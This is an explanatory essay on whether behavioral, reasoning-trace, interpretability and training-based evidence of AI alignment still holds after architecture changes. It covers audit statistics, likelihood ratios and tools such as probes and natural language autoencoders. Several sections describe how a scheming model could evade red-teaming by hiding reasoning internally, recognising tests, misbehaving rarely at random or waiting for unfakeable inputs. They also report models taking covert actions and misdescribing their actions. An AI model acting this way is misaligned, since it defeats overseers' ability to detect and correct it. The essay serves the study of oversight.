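# Behavioral and Internals-Based Evidence of AI Alignment When Architectures Change

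## Kinds of evidence and what each depends on

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Developers and outside auditors cannot measure alignment directly, so they infer it from how a system behaves, what it writes while it works on a problem, what happens in its internal computations, and how its developer trained it. Nearly all leading systems so far share one basic design, the transformer, and most methods for gathering this evidence were developed on transformers.

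Suppose a developer ran thousands of tests on a model and saw no sabotage, read its written reasoning and found no plotting, and built a detector for deception from its internal signals. If the developer then builds a successor with a different architecture, which of those results still apply to the successor?

Something close to this happened in September 2026. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) recounts a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but did not deny the report. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Sebastian Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra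 uses the technique, but stresses that OpenAI has not confirmed it. Safety researchers were alarmed because they rely on reading models' reasoning, and how much that reveals depends on the architecture.

### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends that list through a stack of blocks, often several dozen. Inside each block, a step called attention lets the computation at one position in the text use information from earlier positions, and a second step then transforms each position separately. The output of the last block gives a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole stack again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

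A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and in most current systems they stay fixed during use. Its activations are the intermediate values computed as an input passes through the blocks, so they differ from one prompt to the next. Examiners also use gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a weight or activation changed slightly.

Architecture means the structure of this computation: how many blocks there are, how they connect, and whether any of them repeat. Other architectures include state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token, and diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds. The training recipe is the data, objectives and stages that produce the weights, typically a long stage of predicting the next token in human text followed by stages that reward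 good answers. The interface is the channel through which people use the finished model. In a chat window, the model receives and returns text. For computer use, as Raschka describes it, a program around the model sends it screenshots, the model outputs clicks and keystrokes, and the program carries them out.

A developer can put old weights behind a new interface, or keep the architecture and change the training recipe. But a successor model often differs in interface, architecture and training recipe all at once. If an old finding then fails to hold, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

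### What an examiner can see

What an examiner can learn depends on what the developer provides. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted them to AI.

With black-box access, an examiner can write inputs, submit them and study the outputs. That is enough to run test sets, try attacks by hand, and search automatically for inputs that cause failures, including attacks first developed on a different, open model. Gray-box access adds some internal quantities, such as certain activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. An examiner who has the probabilities can tell whether an attack is getting closer to working and use that to guide the search.

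White-box access covers all weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). The examiner can calculate which change to an input would push the model towards failure, alter activations in the middle of a computation, trace the mechanism behind a behavior, or check whether a little fine-tuning restores an ability that the developer had suppressed. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can offer most of this remotely by running the examiner's programs on its own servers, so that nobody can copy the weights. They call this "de facto white-box" access.

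Their last category, outside-the-box access, covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. An examiner needs it to base an argument on how the system was trained, because white-box access to a finished model does not include the training data.

Papers define levels of access differently, so a reader of an audit has to check what its terms mean. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include written reasoning in what black-box examiners sometimes receive. They also separate access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed. The lowest of their three access levels pairs black-box access with minimal information, and the highest pairs white-box access with comprehensive information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)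 classes custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, note that some interpretability tools need the activations of only a single layer, so an examiner can use them with gray-box access. Casper and colleagues' table of techniques reserves such work for deeper access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, differs most from the others. Its gray tier covers the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that runs someone else's model, but not the model's internals.

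### What an examiner sees and what the conclusion assumes

The access tier describes what the examiner looked at, not what must be true of the system's design for the observation to support the conclusion. People often confuse the two and assume that findings about behavior always carry over to a new architecture while findings about internals never do.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found no confirmed instance of research sabotage in the four models it evaluated. Concluding from this behavioral result that the models would not sabotage research in real use requires assuming that they act the same way outside the test and that the test tasks resemble the real ones. Neither assumption is specific to transformers, but both are about the system, and a redesign that made a model better at recognizing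 tests would weaken the inference even if the test stayed the same.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists as an advantage of black-box audits that they are agnostic to the underlying mechanism, so an auditor need not update the audit when the training pipeline changes. This is true of the procedure, since an examiner can give the new model the same test as soon as it is ready. However, the old scores describe only the old model, and the test may no longer be a good one for the new model.

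A probe is a small classifier that an examiner fits to one particular model to read some property from its activations. If the architecture changes, the activations it read may no longer exist in the same form, so the examiner has to fit and validate a new probe. An argument from training depends instead on the training recipe. If the developer keeps the recipe, the argument applies to the successor before anyone has tested it, but it includes no observation of the new system.

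An example from Casper and colleagues shows how much an inference from internals can depend on assumptions. An auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With only the model's outputs, the auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to activations, the auditor can also train a classifier on them to tell whether a user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model seems to have no information about the user's politics that it could use to pander. But this inference holds only if the information isn't stored in a form the classifier cannot read or in a part of the network the auditor did not examine. The architecture partly determines which forms and locations are possible.

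| Kind of evidence | What the examiner looks at | Access needed | What the conclusion assumes | Changes that can break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Answers and actions, in tests and in use | Black-box | The system acts the same way when nobody is testing it, and the tests resemble its real work | Better recognition of tests; a new interface |
| Written reasoning | Text that the model produces on the way to an answer or action | Black-box, if the developer reveals the text | Hard reasoning has to pass through the text, and the text means what it appears to mean | An architecture that reasons more internally; training that grades the reasoning itself |
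| Internals | Activations, weights, gradients | Gray-box or white-box | The tool reads the right quantities, and the model represents concepts in a form the tool can detect | An architecture that stores or routes information differently; retraining that shifts the representations |
| Training | Data, objectives and stages | Outside-the-box | This recipe reliably produces these goals in this kind of network | New data or objectives; an architecture that learns something different from the same data |

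The assumptions in the fourth column are plausible at present. For *Loss of Oversight*, another UK AISI report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current oversight depends on properties of today's systems that could change. UK AISI's summary of that report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, gives as examples text-based reasoning, a limited ability to game evaluations, and internal representations that humans can interpret. Taylor and colleagues count more than twenty ways such properties could erode, though they call any single pathway uncertain, and much of this is expert judgment about the future.

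### Marr's levels of analysis

Some assumptions concern lower-level details of a system's design than others. In 1982, the computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels of analysis that can be used to sort them, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to AI. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

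Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register. At the computational level it does addition, so the order in which items are rung up doesn't affect the total. At the algorithmic level it might add in base ten, though binary would work equally well. At the implementation level it uses gears or chips. A shopkeeper who understands addition understands something about every working register, but knowing which gear carries the one is no use after the shop switches to electronic registers.

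In a language model, the implementation level covers the artificial neurons and circuits, and the computational level starts from the training objective. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and others that predicts a model's behavior from that objective. A system that learned by predicting the next token should do better when the correct answer is common text, even on tasks where commonness is irrelevant. GPT-4 showed this pattern. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, a number that people write less often. On a simple cipher, it scored 51% when the solution was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

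That argument doesn't involve attention or blocks, so it should apply to any architecture that learns by the same objective. It would no longer be supported if the objective changed. The percentages come from a 2023 model, and newer training recipes add long stages with other objectives.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) also places behavioral tests at the computational level, and recommends them for comparing models with different internal architectures because they need no access to internals. The levels do not correspond exactly to the access tiers, however. Ku and colleagues list systematic errors and similarity judgments, which are behavioral data, among the ways to work out a model's algorithm. A researcher who infers an algorithm from a pattern of errors is making a claim about the model's internals, and that claim may no longer hold after a redesign, just like one based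 on activations.

### Two cases that cross the line

Written reasoning is an output, so an examiner can read it without opening the model. But the main argument for trusting it, which Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, depends on the architecture. While a transformer works on one token, information moves only from earlier blocks to later ones. Attention lets a position use information from earlier positions, but it never sends a result from a late block back to an early one. To get a result back to an early block, the model has to write a token and then read it. A long enough chain of reasoning, in which each step needs the result of the step before, therefore has to pass through the text at some point. The text serves as working memory, and a reader can see that part of it.

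The argument establishes that the information is in the text, but not that humans can understand it. For the second point, Korbak and colleagues rely on the training recipe, since models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so tend to use words as people do. They also warn that grading the reasoning itself during training may make it a less faithful record. Evidence from written reasoning therefore requires only black-box access, but it depends on both architecture and recipe. A looped transformer, which runs the same blocks several times before each token, can carry out longer chains of steps that don't appear in the text.

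By contrast, some methods need complete access to the internals but aim to work on any neural network. They are motivated by the difficulty of measuring rare failures through testing. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) notes that if a network misbehaves with probability p, measuring that probability by sampling its behavior may take on the order of 1/p tests, or about a million for a one-in-a-million failure. A heuristic estimator would instead use the network's weights and arguments about their structure to make a best guess at such a quantity. It would not need a strict proof or an explanation that a human could follow, and the idea is not specific to transformers.

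So far the results are modest. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons with random weights, which are among the simplest neural networks. Trained networks remain an open problem, and the paper suggests that handling them will probably require access to the course of their training. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also draws on the training process. Neural networks start from random weights and improve by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections, so researchers might learn arguments about a network by gradient descent too, in parallel with its training. If this works, the examiner would no longer need assumptions about architecture but would need one about training. A developer who kept no record of the training run, or who produced the network some other way, might not be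 able to use this approach.

### How a finding loses force

The likelihood ratio gives a measure of how strongly a finding supports a conclusion. It is the probability of the finding if the system is aligned, divided by the probability of the same finding if the system is misaligned. A ratio of 1 means that the finding is worthless as evidence, because both kinds of system would produce it equally often. To update a belief, multiply the odds by the ratio:

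odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Here is an example with invented numbers. A monitor reads a model's written reasoning on 500 hard tasks and finds no sign of sabotage. An aligned model would produce a clean record 95% of the time and trigger false alarms the other 5%. A misaligned model of the old design has to do much of its planning in text, so it would produce a clean record only 19% of the time. A clean record is therefore 0.95 / 0.19 = 5 times as likely from an aligned model as from a misaligned one. Someone who started at odds of 4 to 1 that the model is aligned (80%) moves to 20 to 1 (about 95%).

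The successor reasons more internally. The developer repeats the exercise with the same tasks and monitor, and the record is clean again. But a misaligned model of the new design can plan without writing much, and would still produce a clean record 76% of the time. The ratio is now 0.95 / 0.76 = 1.25, so the same starting odds rise only to 5 to 1, about 83%. The developer can report "no sign of sabotage in 500 tasks" both times, but the second result is much weaker evidence of alignment. In these terms, portability is how much of the ratio remains after the design changes. A change could also raise the ratio if the new design made misbehavior harder to hide.

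Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. If the starting hypothesis is that the model is aligned, the likelihood ratio for a clean result is one minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the miss rate. A developer can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the monitor on models that it has good reason to trust. The miss rate is more likely to shift with the architecture, and it is harder to estimate because the developer needs misaligned systems of the new design and will rarely have any except those it makes on purpose.

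Cen and Alur also compare the starting hypothesis to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. A change of architecture also raises the question of who carries that burden. If regulators presume that the old miss rate still applies, critics have to show that it does not; otherwise, the developer has to measure again. The choice matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, because they may combine many findings from earlier models.

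Researchers hold roughly four views on which evidence should carry the most weight when designs keep changing. Advocates of behavioral evidence would rely chiefly on what a system does, because the same tests and monitors can run on any design. Advocates of interpretability reply that a misaligned system may behave well whenever it suspects a test, so only its internals can reveal the misalignment. Others would rely on evidence about training, because the training process shapes a system's goals and often stays much the same when the architecture changes. A fourth group argues that methods tied to current designs will become obsolete when those designs do, and that researchers should look for principles that hold for any design.

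## The case for relying on behavior

Whatever its goals, a misaligned system can do damage only through its outputs, such as the code it writes, the messages it sends and the commands it runs. Behavioral tests measure those outputs directly. A probe reading or a fact about the training data matters only if it helps predict those outputs.

Behavioral tests are also easy to reuse across designs because, as Cen and Alur observed, they do not depend on a system's internal mechanism. The software that runs the tests needs little change, provided the new system still takes in text and returns text or tool calls.

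In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a case where a tool that reads a model's internals indicates that an action is malicious, but people cannot see what is wrong with the action even after an explanation. He doubts that this would persuade anyone to take a costly step such as withdrawing the model, however well supported the tool was. Internals could still help by leading examiners to an input on which the model does something visibly terrible.

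### How an automated audit works

Reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so developers now have models test other models. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is a widely used example. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI made it a major part of its sabotage evaluations.

An audit starts with a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation and what to probe for. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added seeds, including some in which the target (the model under test) receives private information that could exonerate someone, or can call on a second model that has no safety constraints.

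An auditor model reads the seed and simulates the people and systems around the target. It writes the target's standing instructions, the user's messages and the results of tool calls, so if the target tries to open a file, the auditor makes up the contents. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's in-house version, notes that the investigating model can also write the start of the target's reply, or rewind the conversation and try another approach. In Petri 2.0, a classifier checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back for rewriting, because a target that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Judge models then read the transcript and score it from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as deceiving the user, cooperating with misuse and taking unrequested drastic action.

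For the January 2026 release, Anthropic ran each target on 181 seeds with two different auditors, which gave 362 transcripts. Judges from three companies scored every transcript, for 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for acting without being asked and then misdescribing what it had done.

These scores are good for comparing models but mean little in absolute terms. They depend on how many seeds give the target an opening to misbehave, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. When Anthropic rewrote seeds to make the temptations less obvious, several models took less unprompted initiative than they had on the originals, probably because some of them missed the temptation.

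It is harder to say whether an audit would catch a dangerous model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide the sabotage, and on two benign models. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model.

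### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and an examiner runs n independent trials drawn from the same mix of uses. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people then use the system 100 million times, a failure rate at that bound would produce 30,000 failures, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one expected failure over those uses, the examiner would need 300 million clean trials, three times the number of uses.

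A bound of 0.03% may be good enough for a failure that does modest harm, such as a rude reply, but it provides little reassurance if a single failure could be catastrophic.

The formula doesn't depend on architecture, which is an advantage, but it does require the trials to resemble actual use and the grader to notice failures. A grader that catches half of the failures doubles the bound to 6/n. Audits like Petri's don't meet the first condition because they deliberately test unusual situations. Therefore, 362 clean transcripts from such an audit would not show that the model fails in less than 1% of ordinary use.

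OpenAI researchers tried to meet that condition in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) by testing on real conversations. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior and, after release, compared the forecast rates with the actual ones. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But the method can't reliably detect rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the simulation would miss it about 90% of the time.

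### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Trials that all pass may still differ in how close they came to failure. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one run and dangerous instructions on another. Two queries might both get a refusal on the first try, even though the chance that a single sampled reply shows the bad behavior is one in a billion for one query and one in a thousand for the other. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability and use differences in it to predict failures that have not yet occurred.

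Most of the danger comes from the few worst queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of n queries. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow a power law:

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k depend on the model, the behavior and the source of the queries. A result in extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect a power law. The method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). On this scale, the power law is a straight line against log n. The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it.

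In an example with invented numbers, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the bad behavior about 1.7% of the time, although the examiner may never have seen it happen.

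Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. The method also worked fairly well for power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though these may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

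The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, but real attackers adapt. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, far less than the step from a test set to billions of uses. The method also depends on near misses. If a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger absent from the test set, the elicitation probabilities may give no sign of it, leaving no trend to extend.

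Most of the experiments also require gray-box access, because they read the model's token probabilities. Estimating tiny probabilities by repeated sampling instead would take a lot of computation. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that needs only prompts and replies. They keep the prompts that drew the worst replies, generate variations on them and repeat, then multiply the fractions that passed each stage to get the probability of the worst behavior. The method worked on 12 models, but they studied runaway length and repetition rather than sabotage, and their probabilities refer to an artificial set of prompts, not to real use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead alters a model's activations to make an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often, samples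 from that version and corrects for the change. The resulting estimate is about behavior, but getting it on a new architecture would require a way to steer that architecture's activations.

### The same behavior fits many goals

More trials lower the statistical bound, but they help less with a second problem, which is that a record of behavior does not reveal the goal behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied an AI that tries to learn what humans want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

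An agent can be modeled as a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The policy π is the complete rule for what the agent does in every situation. An observer sees only the policy and looks for a planner and reward function that satisfy p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore its input and always output π. For example, a chess player who always loses may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well.

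The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The agent wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- In every situation, the agent wants to do exactly what it does.
- The agent wants the opposite of what it does and always picks the worst option by its own lights.

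Reversing both the goal and the planner in any sensible explanation gives another explanation of about the same complexity. Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and planner together, so the result holds for programming languages that meet a technical definition of "reasonable". The further claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments.

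The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the entire policy, so its conclusion holds however much testing is done. But someone who knew everything a system would ever do could check whether any of it was harmful without knowing the system's goals. Examiners care about goals because they have seen only a finite sample of behavior and want to predict the rest. An aligned system and one that is waiting for a better opportunity can give identical answers on all 10,000 tests and differ on the next one.

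People infer one another's goals, often successfully. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot learn these from observation alone. Someone evaluating an AI system needs similar assumptions, for example that a model which is competent in tests is also competent at pursuing whatever goals it has. It is unclear how well these assumptions suit an unfamiliar design.

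### Could red-teaming rule out scheming?

Here, a schemer is a badly misaligned model that deliberately tries to defeat its developer's safety measures. Behavioral red-teaming means searching hard for inputs that make a model do something terrible. In Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* (2024), Buck Shlegeris argues that such a search might well expose a schemer, but that finding nothing would not show that there is none.

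Shlegeris imagines a developer who wants to block 95% of schemers and is willing to block 10% of innocent models by mistake. An innocent model would then be 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely to pass as a schemer, a likelihood ratio that Shlegeris rounds to 20. Passing would lower the estimated probability that a model is scheming from 20% to about 1%. Shlegeris guesses that red-teaming can achieve a ratio of about 2. Even a method that gives the right verdict 90% of the time has a ratio of only 9.

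One reason for the low guess is that a schemer could wait for inputs that nobody could plausibly have faked, such as a million tokens of research papers and experimental results from after its training. Another is that it could misbehave rarely and at random. If it misbehaved on one input in 100,000, it would pass 10,000 tests about 90% of the time, so a clean record would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Yet 100 million uses would produce about 1,000 attempts. Shlegeris thinks developers could probably afford to test on 0.1% as many inputs as they will see in deployment. By the 3/n rule, a clean result on that scale leaves room for 3,000 failures, whatever the deployment's size. The rare-failure strategy does not work, though, if the model will get only a handful of chances to do serious harm, because it can't pass up most of them.

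Current models are fragile enough that an aggressive automated search will probably find bad behavior in almost any of them. That behavior may be a sign of scheming, or the model may only have been confused by a strange input. Finding nothing is also inconclusive, because the search may not have been thorough enough.

The ratio of 2 is a guess, and audits have improved since 2024. Treutlein and colleagues provide some data, but too little to refute it. Their audit caught all three saboteurs, which puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at 63% (using the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for so few trials). Even if the audit never flagged an innocent model, the likelihood ratio could be as low as 1.6. A saboteur that hides should also be harder to catch than these were.

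Tom Davidson is more hopeful. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, he expects evidence of scheming to turn up if scheming exists. If weak schemers behave well, he argues, developers can have them build better tests for the next generation. A later model would then have to be much more capable than the weak schemers to defeat, on its first attempt, tests they had spent a long time designing. This argument depends on the weak schemers doing that work honestly, which is hard to check when a model is scheming.

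*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could also use tests to argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. Shlegeris, a co-author, considers it sounder to argue that a model can't do serious harm, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried, than to argue from a clean red-teaming record that it doesn't want to cause harm.

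Developers can also keep observing a model after release, when real use removes the need to fake realistic inputs. Taylor and colleagues consider monitoring actions alone a floor for oversight where harmful actions are plainly incriminating, but they do not think it is sufficient by itself. Monitoring after release also helps only if people can survive and correct the first failure.

### Rerunning a test and reusing its result

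The claim that behavioral evidence works for any architecture can mean that an examiner can rerun a test on a new design, or that the old result still applies to it. Only the second meaning depends on assumptions about how similar the two designs are, because the examiner is predicting that the new design would have scored the same instead of observing its behavior.

It is sometimes reasonable to reuse one model's audit results for another. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported audit results for Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similarly aligned, because the two share one underlying model. But Anthropic reruns the audit for new models. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best result of any of its models so far. In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5, which it would have missed by reusing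 the Opus 5 score.

Williams and colleagues compared the two approaches for GPT-5.4. They tested their simulation, which is a rerun, against a forecast that every kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, which is reuse. The rerun was more accurate for 11 of 20 categories, but no better overall on their main measure. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. Reuse therefore did well when rates changed little. But before release, the developer doesn't know which rates will change, and a new architecture gives more reason to expect that some will.

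A rerun can also mislead. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had looked something up. The simulation predicted that this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it happened in 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They also caution that their results all come from one series of models and are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Newer tools try to make testing more like real use. For example, Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* audits a model inside the actual coding software that people use it with, including its real instructions and tools.

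A clean result on a rerun is also weaker evidence than it was the first time if the developer has trained the successor on scenarios like those in the test. Shlegeris warns that a schemer may have learned from that training to recognize such scenarios or to be more careful in them.

An audit's track record also may not carry over to a new architecture. Treutlein and colleagues measured how well their audit caught particular saboteurs built from particular models, so a developer who changes architectures would have to repeat that experiment as well as the audit.

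## The case for looking inside the system

An aligned model and one that is waiting for a better opportunity can pass the same tests. Their weights stay fixed during use, so if they will act differently on some later input, the computation inside them must already differ during the tests. The case for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior, starts from this difference, though its existence doesn't mean anyone can find it.

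Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leave open when an auditor needs more. Advocates of deeper access think that auditors always need more than black-box access to support a claim about alignment.

### What each form of access can reveal

Casper and colleagues argue that a clean record in black-box audits cannot rule out failures on inputs that nobody tried, and that the examiner's choice of queries biases the result. Asking the model for its reasons helps little, because language models' justifications tend not to match their actual reasoning.

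Attacks calculated from gradients often look like gibberish that no person would think to type. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

Altering activations directly could help examiners test a model that misbehaves only on a secret trigger, because they wouldn't have to guess the trigger. But it can also create states that no real input would cause, and a failure in such a state may be weak evidence of how the model behaves on real inputs.

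In several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. An examiner who can see the training data can trace a problem to its source. Researchers who audited some widely used datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

Much of that argument concerns misuse, bias and ordinary errors. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) focuses on deception. Apollo, which tests frontier models for deceptive behavior, argues that evaluators must now assume that models recognize tests and that this affects every black-box result. It lists findings that depended on deeper access:

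- **Raw written reasoning:** Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated in writing that they were in a test.
- **The ability to edit that reasoning:** When researchers removed the passages in which OpenAI's o3 suspected a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.
- **Activations:** Anthropic's tools found signs of unwritten suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, while the rate of written suspicion was 0.8%.

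Apollo also asks for fine-tuning access, versions of models with weaker safety training, and the controls that some developers use to suppress a model's suspicion during tests. Apollo would benefit from this access, but the o3 result supports its request, because a black-box test that did not suppress the model's suspicion would have understated the rate of covert actions by almost half.

The 6.5% figure is harder to assess because it depends on tools that turn activations into claims about what a model suspects, and nobody can check those claims by observing a suspicion directly.

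### How three tools read activations

At a given layer and token, a model's activation is a list of numbers, h, often several thousand long. To build a **probe** for dishonesty, an examiner collects activations from examples labeled honest or dishonest and looks for weights w and an offset b such that

score = w · h + b

is high for dishonest examples and low for honest ones. A simple choice for w is the average dishonest activation minus the average honest one. The examiner then tries the probe on labeled examples that it has not seen, which gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, and therefore a likelihood ratio.

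That ratio holds only for cases like the labeled ones. The probe may have learned something that merely accompanied dishonesty in the examples, such as an evasive tone. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. This kind of probe works only if the examiner can read an activation at the same place each time and a weighted sum can pick out the property. The probe adds very little computation.

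A probe answers only the question that its builder thought to ask. A **sparse autoencoder** needs no labels and can turn up concepts that nobody was looking for. It is a response to superposition, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes as the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features then overlap, and each neuron takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder converts h into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, …, almost all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction d for each active feature:

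ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

In a standard version, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activation accurately while keeping the total feature strength low. A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a name. The evidence takes the form "a feature that seems to concern AI regulation was active here". It depends on the name being right and on the model really building its activations from a small number of directions. A concept that was rare in the text used to train the autoencoder may get no feature at all.

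*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into English. A **natural language autoencoder** (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

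Nothing in this objective requires the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, which gets the verbalizer into the habit of writing English. They measure quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the activations)

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

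*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related tool, the activation oracle, which is a lightly fine-tuned version of the monitored model that answers questions about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to an NLA's unprompted descriptions than to an oracle's answers, because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can lead the oracle to guess a plausible answer.

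NLAs require more of the architecture than the other tools. The model must write fluent language, accept a vector where it normally receives a word, and have layers at which the reconstructor can be cut off. The choice of layer also matters. In one audit, an NLA that read activations from just before the model's midpoint detected a hidden motive, while NLAs that read from two-thirds of the way through missed it. NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same model, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully.

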